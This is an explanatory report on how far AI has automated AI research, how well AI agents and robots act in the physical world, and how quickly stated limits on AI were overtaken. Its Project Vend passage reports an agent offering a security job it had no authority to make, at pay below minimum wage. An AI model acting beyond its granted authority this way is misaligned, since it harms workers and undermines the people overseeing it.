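An agent that codes quickly can still waste a lot of computing power on poor experiments. Choosing good ones takes research taste, which also separates an Automated Coder from a Superhuman AI Researcher. Kanke designed rTaste to test this taste. In October 2026, six models, working alone or in teams, read seven recent papers and proposed 415 experiments in sets of five. They ranked each set before any had run. Other agents then attempted every experiment, so Kanke could check whether the models had ranked the best ones highest.

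The models had many reasonable ideas. AI auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new, but reviewers judged only 73 of those to be non-obvious and to go beyond the original paper. About 44% of all proposals matched lists of obvious follow-ups. For one paper, all four of the larger models listed the same check first, both alone and in teams. The models differed considerably, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol producing two-thirds of the non-obvious proposals that went beyond a paper.

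The agents were less good at choosing among their own ideas. An agent's first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate but no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals, so reading the code and searching the literature had not measurably improved the agents' predictions.

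Kanke did not compare the agents with human researchers, who might also struggle to rank five cheap experiments. The judges were also AI models, so they might miss the same things the agents miss. Research that Kanke cites shows why it matters to carry out the ideas. Experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had tried the ideas.

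Kanke cites a 2026 METR risk assessment of agents at four leading developers, which found no sign that agents were choosing research priorities or setting budgets at any of them. Some of this could be caution, but together with the rTaste results, it suggests that AI does a large share of the labour in AI research and a much smaller share of the directing.

### A feedback loop with three stages

Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three stages. First, better models supply more research labour. Second, the extra labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power. Third, the extra effort produces better models.

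When AI systems help build better AI systems, progress keeps speeding up only if, roughly, each improvement leads to a larger one. Otherwise the gains shrink each time, unless people add computing power or staff.

METR's assessment led Davidson to think that the first stage is much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in capabilities brought a large increase in research labour. Davidson raised the estimate for the third stage only slightly. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise it more, because on that view research effort must have produced more progress than expected. nostalgebraist's explanation, that a new training method made each hour of research more productive, would fit this view.

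Scarce computing power could break the loop at the second stage. On the strictest view, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows. Davidson thinks the evidence rules out this view, because progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic devoted much more computing power to experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the doubling is weaker evidence against a bottleneck.

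Computing time could also become a bottleneck later. Suppose each experiment takes four days of a researcher's work and one day of computing. Making the labour 2.7 times as fast cuts the total from five days to about two and a half, which doubles the pace. Making it ten times as fast raises the pace to about 3.6 times the original. Even if the labour took no time at all, the pace could not exceed five times the original, because each experiment would still need a day of computing.

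With the formula Tadepalli uses, ten times as much labour gives a 3.5-fold acceleration, almost the same as in the five-day example. A hundred times as much gives a 12.6-fold acceleration, compared with 4.8-fold in that example. The two models hardly differ at the uplift Cotra estimates for today, so it may not be possible to tell from present data which is closer to the truth.

Good research taste could relieve the shortage by getting more information from each experiment. But Davidson notes that some algorithms may show their benefits only in very large training runs, so small experiments would miss them, however many were run. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

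Over a longer period, the supply of chips may matter more. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Once the leading companies hold a large share of the world's computing power, they can grow only about as fast as the industry builds new capacity. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building fast enough to maintain their present growth would require dramatic economic changes.

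Davidson still expects fully automated AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the loop does not accelerate.

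## How well do AI systems act in the physical world outside the laboratory?

An AI system can do most AI research on computers alone, but it has to make something move to restock a shelf or replace an empty bottle. A language model can do this by directing people or existing machines through software, for example by messaging a barista or commanding a robot to walk forward. Alternatively, a vision-language-action model (VLA) can turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Some robots combine the two, with a language model planning the job and a VLA moving the arms.

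### Businesses that AI agents run through people

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests how well agents can run small businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. By December 2025, newer models had largely ended the loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Better tools and an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer helped.

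People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The agent couldn't make payments, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Staff also had to stop it from making bad decisions. After a report of shoplifting, the agent tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs has since given agents a shop and a café to run. At the shop, in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs (Fortune, 2026). The café, in Stockholm, has been managed since mid-April 2026 by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff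 and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas do the physical work and get their instructions by text message.

Mona was much worse at running a kitchen it had never seen from day to day. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot its earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could take in. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had similarly forgotten the policy it had written when it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

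Neither business has done well. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, including some setup costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A visitor to the San Francisco shop found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

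The losses are weak evidence about the agents' ability, because many new cafés lose money under human managers and nobody ran a comparison. The eggs and the forgotten policy are more informative, because an agent that directs people in a laboratory would also need to know what equipment is in the room and remember what it ordered last month.

### Language models that control robots through code

A language model can also direct a machine by calling its existing functions. *Butter-Bench* (2025), another Andon Labs test, gave models tools to take photographs, view a map, drive a robot to a chosen point and send messages. To "pass the butter", the models had to navigate and understand what people wanted. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%.

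In August 2025, Anthropic tested a harder kind of control by having eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The researchers split into two teams, and Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot.

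*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes on those tasks, and the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes.

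Those tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the camera and writing software to drive the robot. Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring it back. Controlling the push requires noticing that the ball has gone off course, relating the error to the last command and quickly correcting the next one. The human teams had not managed to program this either, although they could nudge the ball back with a hand controller. A researcher with more robotics experience did program it, so the robot was capable of the task.

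### From camera images to motor commands

Ji explains in *From π0 to π0.7* that a robot arm needs smooth, continuous control while new camera images keep arriving. Unlike a chatbot, which can pause between words without harm, an arm can't pause while a cup is slipping out of its grip. A vision-language-action (VLA) model therefore produces short bursts of movement instead of sentences.

One example is π0.7, a robot model that the American company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines a Google language model of four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with an "action expert" of 860 million. When the robot is told to "put the cup in the sink", the language model helps identify both objects in the camera images, and the action expert generates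 the motions.

Developers usually start with a model trained on text and images, so it can recognise objects such as cups. People then steer robots through many tasks by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movement of every joint. The VLA learns to predict the operator's next movements from the images and the task instruction. Developers can refine it further with recordings of one task, or let the robot practise and reward its successful attempts.

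These recordings are scarce. People have put trillions of words on the internet, but almost nobody had a reason to record the joint movements involved in washing a cup. An operator who steers one robot for eight hours produces at most eight hours of data. The recordings also transfer poorly between robots, because the motion that lifts a cup with two metal fingers is wrong for a hand with five.

Companies are trying to get more out of the data they have. The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that learns from recordings of many kinds of robot. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a compact version of that model's successor can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

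π0.7 can also recombine skills it learned separately. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot folding laundry although the training data contained no laundry-folding by that robot. Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes* adds that only two recordings in the training data involved an air fryer, and neither showed any cooking. The robot still cooked a sweet potato in one. That is encouraging for anyone who can't record every task in advance, but a cooked potato is a demonstration and doesn't show how often the robot would succeed.

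### Measured success on real robots

Google DeepMind has published success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, which it released in July 2026. One model plans the job and tracks its progress, while a vision-language-action (VLA) model controls the robot's body. The table gives DeepMind's own results, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

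| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
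| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Small differences between tasks greatly affect reliability. The robot unscrews a bulb far more reliably than it screws one in, probably because screwing it in requires lining up the thread first. eesel AI concludes that hands with more moving parts did worse at fine work. But the hands and grippers did different tasks, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the hand and how much from the difficulty of the task.

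Since September, general-purpose language models have overtaken specialised models on some robot tests. XDOF, a robotics company, runs a benchmark called Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each and people label the mistakes and collisions. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts, a rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. XDOF expects models to saturate the benchmark soon.

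Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many such benchmarks into an index, and language models now hold the top two places. Playground has followed five of these benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2025, the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on 17% of their tasks. That share rose to 25% by August 2026 and to 43% by November.

The hardest tasks remain slow and expensive. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of them. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, including the failed attempts, which account for most of the time and money. Playground calculates that a system that finished nine in ten would take only about three minutes and $12 per completed task, even if single attempts got no faster or cheaper.

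Playground projects that the best system could reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, but expects about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster projection is based on little evidence, because about three-quarters of the index's three-month gain came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results arrived within eight days of each other.

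Ilie and colleagues say that Claude's earlier progress in robotics came from general improvement, without a concerted effort to train it for robots. Playground suspects that the jump came from AI companies starting such training, because the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding scores predict. If so, robot skill could grow quickly while companies work on the easiest gains, and then slow down.

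Success on separate tasks also doesn't mean a robot can do a job. Robots' Last Exam, a new test, covers ten real work settings, including making milk tea, brewing coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

### Staged demonstrations

Over 24 hours on 2 and 3 November, the Chinese manufacturer Agibot livestreamed six of its humanoid robots working in a Shanghai convenience store. They completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 item retrievals and deliveries, and 147 coffees made for customers, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

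That averages one task per robot every five minutes, and about 40% of the tasks were greetings. Calculating a success rate would require the number of failed attempts. TechSpot also notes that Agibot's figures don't show how much human help, charging or maintenance the robots needed.

The event was more informative than most promotional videos because it ran for a full day, visitors deliberately got in the robots' way, and two of the six robots failed the company's assessment. One was too slow at checking and refilling shelves. The other, a cleaning robot, came across a full bin, left its route and ended up outside the shop. Short clips of successful attempts rarely show how a robot responds to unexpected events, which is what laboratory staff most need to know before leaving one unattended.

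### Does Moravec's paradox still hold?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to make one see and move like a one-year-old. The idea that skills easy for people can be hard for machines became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors evolved these skills over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The shortage of robot data may be another reason the pattern has lasted, since people write down how they solve equations but not how hard they grip a cup.

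A simulation from November 2026 comes close to testing the paradox directly, because it mixes reasoning puzzles with housework. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a virtual Unitree G1 humanoid in ten tasks. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

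GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at adding numbers on an abacus and playing a given melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Moravec would have predicted this, since most children can push clothes into a washing machine before they can add on an abacus.

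Other results fit less well. In every navigation attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, and walking is a skill one-year-olds are just learning. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, which needs a fairly precise hand. Whether the object is rigid and predictable seems to matter more. 量子位 describes a similar pattern among robot models in general, which do well at simple grasping and placing but much worse with tools, soft objects and complicated contact. Cloth is also difficult to simulate, which may have made the laundry task harder than it would be on a real robot.

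Models have begun to handle soft objects too. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, no model had unfolded a T-shirt in 143 valid attempts on Ember-0's real robots. GPT-6.2 Astra did, and it also tied a knot in a rope. The paradox still gives a fair idea of which skills machines acquire late, but is a poor guide to how long those skills will take.

### What an unattended experimenter would need

The fixed pumps and pipetting machines in automated laboratories avoid most of these problems because people arrange everything in advance. A robot that replaced those people would have to handle objects it had not seen before. At the 74.2% success rate DeepMind reports for general pick and place, a robot would move ten bottles without a failure only 5% of the time. If it noticed each failure and could retry each bottle once, it would move all ten 50% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and that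 a failed grasp leaves the bottle standing. Identical containers in marked positions can improve the odds, but the robot cannot retry with a bottle of solvent it has broken.

Noticing errors is therefore as important as grip, and it has improved faster. Google DeepMind (2026) trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a reasoning model that sits above the motor controls, to judge whether a task has succeeded and to read gauges. It read industrial instruments with 86% accuracy, up from 23% for the previous version, and with 93% when it could also examine the image with code, according to devtake's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is the brain, not the hands*. Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot already uses it on inspection rounds. Even at 93%, an inspection of 100 gauges would produce about seven wrong readings, so a laboratory would do better to connect its instruments directly to the computer where it can.

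roo (2026) reports that the next version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, identifies when an event happens in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. For a liquid pouring at 10 millilitres a second, that error would be about 10 millilitres, too much for most chemistry without a scale or a metering pump.

Spills are harder to assess. Artificial Analysis allows its simulated robot to spill up to 5% of the water when making filter coffee and 20% when watering plants, but the robot doesn't have to notice the spill or clean it up. The closest result for cleanup is DeepMind's 32% on the dustpan task. To clean up a chemical spill, a robot would also have to know what the liquid was and whether it was safe to touch.

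Safety currently depends on keeping robots away from people. Parada says that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is better than earlier versions at detecting people nearby and can stop the robot if somebody comes too close. DeepMind also introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure. South Korea has approved a trial in which 20 humanoids will share factory space with workers, but the trial needed an exemption from the rules on safety barriers and comes with extra safeguards. Keeping robots away from people is easier in a laboratory that is empty at night, but stopping isn't always safe there, because a robot that stops halfway through pouring acid leaves a hazard for whoever comes in next.

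Endurance may be the largest gap. Parada describes tasks lasting several minutes, and Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that adding memory to its models let them perform complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. A five-day experiment lasts 720 times as long as a ten-minute task. In the near term, a laboratory would probably do better to use fixed machines for repetitive work and a general-purpose robot only for occasional jobs, such as replacing an empty bottle.

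## Which benchmarks and stated limits have been overtaken, and how quickly?

AI systems have passed most of the well-known limits on AI, some within months and some after decades. Loading a dishwasher is one of the few they have not passed. Working out how quickly a limit was passed requires a precise claim, the date someone made it, and a criterion for success. A small difference in any of these can change the answer by years.

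### Chess and Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) noted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that Simon's own program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and concluded that no program could yet play "even amateur chess". He also argued that some kinds of intelligent activity would need an entirely different sort of computer, but his remark about amateur chess was only about the programs of the day.

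Dreyfus's claim about chess programs stayed true for two years. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) recounts his 1967 loss to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus was a self-described rank amateur, so the game showed very little about how programs would do against stronger players. The computer chess champion that Simon had predicted arrived in May 1997, 30 years after his deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

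Deep Blue also refuted a claim by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored and prefer to discuss poetry. Deep Blue could only choose chess moves. As Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, it couldn't even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

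Davis wrote this after Kasparov won a first match against Deep Blue in 1996, and attributed the win to Kasparov's ability to step back from the game and work out where the program was weak. An improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov a year later. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who can't.

Go has many more possible moves than chess, so searching through them as Deep Blue did was impractical. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told *The New York Times* in July 1997 that "it may be a hundred years" before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. It had learned which moves were worth searching from human games and from playing against itself.

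The best Go players had also overrated their own play before AlphaGo, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. They thought a perfect player could give them a head start of only two or three stones, but LeCun puts the real gap at nine or ten.

### Tests of language, knowledge and mathematics

Board games have fixed rules, so researchers also wanted tests that depended on ordinary knowledge. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed one in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), with questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% of such questions right, not far above guessing.

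*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) reports that a language model trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences scored 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The paper also introduced a larger and harder set of the same kind of question, on which the best systems scored at most 79% and people scored 94%.

Models reached human scores faster on broader language tests. When GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, appeared in April 2018, the best system averaged about 70 and people averaged 87.1. A model passed the human score in about 14 months. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor released in May 2019, the best system started at 71.5 and people scored 89.8. A model passed that human score in 20 months. The models that passed the human scores on both tests had first learned to fill in missing words in a huge body of text, then trained briefly on each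 task.

MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. Lee reports that scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Scores can't legitimately go much higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, also led the work on MATH, a 2021 collection of 12,500 competition problems. The best model at the time solved 6.9%, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that making models bigger was an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on a sample of the problems. The warning about size was arguably right, since o1 was a reasoning model and not just a bigger one. MATH checks only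 the final answer, so a model can use faulty reasoning and still be marked correct.

Humanity's Last Exam, which Hendrycks also co-authored, uses much harder questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the exam's January 2025 paper. Lee gives a starting score of 13.4%, for o3-mini, which OpenAI released at the end of that month. Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7% by April 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Claude used tools, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the original 8%. The exam can still separate leading models, and it's too early to count it as passed.

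### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

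Language models hardly improved on the ARC-AGI benchmark for more than four years, going from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. A program without a language model had already solved about 20% in 2020 by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) then reported a score of 75.7% for OpenAI's o3, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

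According to ARC Prize, earlier models retrieved a procedure they had learned and applied it, which fails when no learned procedure fits. o3, one of the first reasoning models, wrote out long chains of reasoning, and ARC Prize guessed that it searched among many chains for one that suited the puzzle. o3 cost $26 per puzzle when it took six samples and $4,560 when it took 1,024, while a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

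OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. But the training is unlikely to explain the whole jump because, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that don't reason before answering still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used rules with more steps, which take people about five minutes to work out. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached about 85% early in 2026.

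The foundation suspects that this progress came partly from practice. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own numbering for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show that anyone leaked the private puzzles.

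It is also unclear what score would match a person's. The official human figure of 100% means that at least two testers, out of as many as ten, solved each puzzle. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a LessWrong post, argues that the figure should be about 53%. It adds that testers had 90 minutes rather than a set number of puzzles, so they could earn the most by skipping hard ones.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with people, which penalises blind trial and error. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly recognised what an action did but misunderstood how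 the game as a whole worked.

About six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run at the highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

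Astra's success came partly from the surrounding software. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Since 62.7% is already far above 0.43%, better memory probably accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. Astra was also good at note-taking, and invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its planned moves.

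ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and nothing changes until the player acts, whereas a real experiment can change while the agent is still thinking.

### An object on a table

In the 2022 podcast interview, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this because it is too obvious, and said that a model trained on text, even a future "GPT 5000", is "never gonna learn about this".

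LeCun gave the example while arguing that text holds only a tiny part of what an intelligent system needs to know, and that machines should learn mainly by predicting what happens next in video. He pointed out that babies learn how objects behave by watching them, long before they can read, and that people had spent 30 years writing down common-sense facts for computers with little success.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 14 months later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled this kind of physical reasoning easily. It probably hadn't memorised LeCun's example, because most of its training text dated from before the interview. But GPT-4 can take images as input, so its success doesn't cleanly show what a model can learn from text alone.

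The argument is weak where it moves from "no text explains this" to "this information is not in any text". A story may mention a jolted table and then spilled tea, or a waiter carrying a tray and the glasses arriving with it. A model gets better at predicting such passages if it represents what happens to objects that rest on other objects. LeCun had described the same effect earlier in the interview. If a sentence says a cat is chasing something in the kitchen, the missing word is likely to be "mouse", because the sentence reflects an underlying reality.

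This pass required no new method, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. Developers trained larger models on more text, then trained them further to answer questions. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, larger models made little progress until they learned to reason at length.

LeCun's broader doubts about how machines learn to act in the physical world have held up much better. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann Lecun*, he said that robots couldn't learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher "like any 10-year-old". GPT-4 could explain what happens to a plate on a moving table, but a robot doing this chore has to pick the plate up. In Artificial Analysis's simulation, language models still rarely got a dish into the rack.

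### Gary Marcus's dated lists

A prediction that AI will not be able to do something by a given date is easier to check than a prediction that it never will. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of current AI methods, has published several lists of dated predictions. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), he named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000 that no single system would manage three of them.

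Marcus's prediction that AI will not work "as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" looks safest, since the leading models still score zero on the manipulation tasks in the Robots' Last Exam. He also doubted that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Agents now write very large programs, but the FrontierCode results suggest that they don't yet do so reliably and without bugs.

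Two items test whether an AI can follow the plot and the characters' motives in a film or a novel. They need judges, because there is no single correct account of why a character acts. The last item, converting "arbitrary proofs" from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, looks the most likely to be overtaken.

Marcus set a shorter deadline in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, doubting that by the end of 2025 AI could learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours. His doubt held up well, as GPT-5.5 failed at nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's simple games several months after the deadline. Astra then mastered them within the year. However, they are turn-based games on a grid, and "almost any new video game" would include much faster and more complicated ones.

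That item reappears in a bet made on 30 December 2024 between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The two left out cooking and other physical work, partly to keep unpredictable advances in hardware from deciding the bet. They added tasks that almost no human can do, such as writing "Pulitzer-caliber books" and making "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement.

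The bet defines the proof task more clearly. The AI would have to correctly convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. Each paper's background results must already exist in a computer-checkable library, or be traceable to one with limited extra reading. A system that converted only 19 correctly would fail, although mathematicians would no doubt find it very useful.

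### The Riemann hypothesis

Some limits were not set as tests for machines. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

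Computer proofs once had a much worse reputation. Dreyfus quotes a reviewer from the early 1960s who wrongly credited a program with discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Pappus had published the proof in about 300 AD, and schoolchildren learn the theorem, which is about triangles with two equal sides. In 1960 the program's designer wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called that prediction totally discredited by 1965.

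The Riemann proof would also count toward the bet, though perhaps not toward the discovery task. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so the judges would have to decide whether that was "little or no human involvement". Also, in mathematics, unlike in most sciences, an AI system can check each step without running an experiment.

### The record from 1965 to 2026

The table summarizes these cases. Each interval starts when the test or claim was first published, and some dates are approximate. A plus sign marks a limit that still stood in early December 2026, and its interval runs to that point.

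| Test or limit | Claim or pass mark | Best result at the time | Passed | Years | What the pass did not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus on chess, 1965 | "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess" | Loss to a ten-year-old | 1967, Mac Hack | 2 | Strength against good players |
| Hofstadter on chess, 1979 | Unbeatable players will be "programs of general intelligence" | Well below champions | 1997, Deep Blue | 18 | Any ability outside chess |
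| Hut on Go, 1997 | "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | Weaker than a keen amateur | 2016, AlphaGo | 19 | Any ability outside Go |
| Winograd schemas, 2012 | About 90% | Near guessing | 2019 | 7 | Success on a harder set |
| GLUE, 2018 | 87.1, the human score | About 70 | 2019 | 1.2 | Success on SuperGLUE |
| SuperGLUE, 2019 | 89.8, the human score | 71.5 | 2021 | 1.7 | Expert knowledge |
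| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | 85%, the contest's main prize mark | About 20% in 2020 | 2024, o3 | 5.1 | Human-level cost |
| MMLU, 2020 | 88%, start of the final plateau | 43.9% | 2024 | 3.7 | Ability to do a job |
| MATH, 2021 | 90%, a medallist's score | 6.9% | 2024, o1 | 3.5 | Ability to write proofs |
| LeCun's table, 2022 | "It's never gonna learn about this" | No score | 2023, GPT-4 | 1.1 | Skill at handling objects |
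| Marcus on cooking, 2022 | No "competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" in 2029 | No score | Not yet | 4.5+ | |
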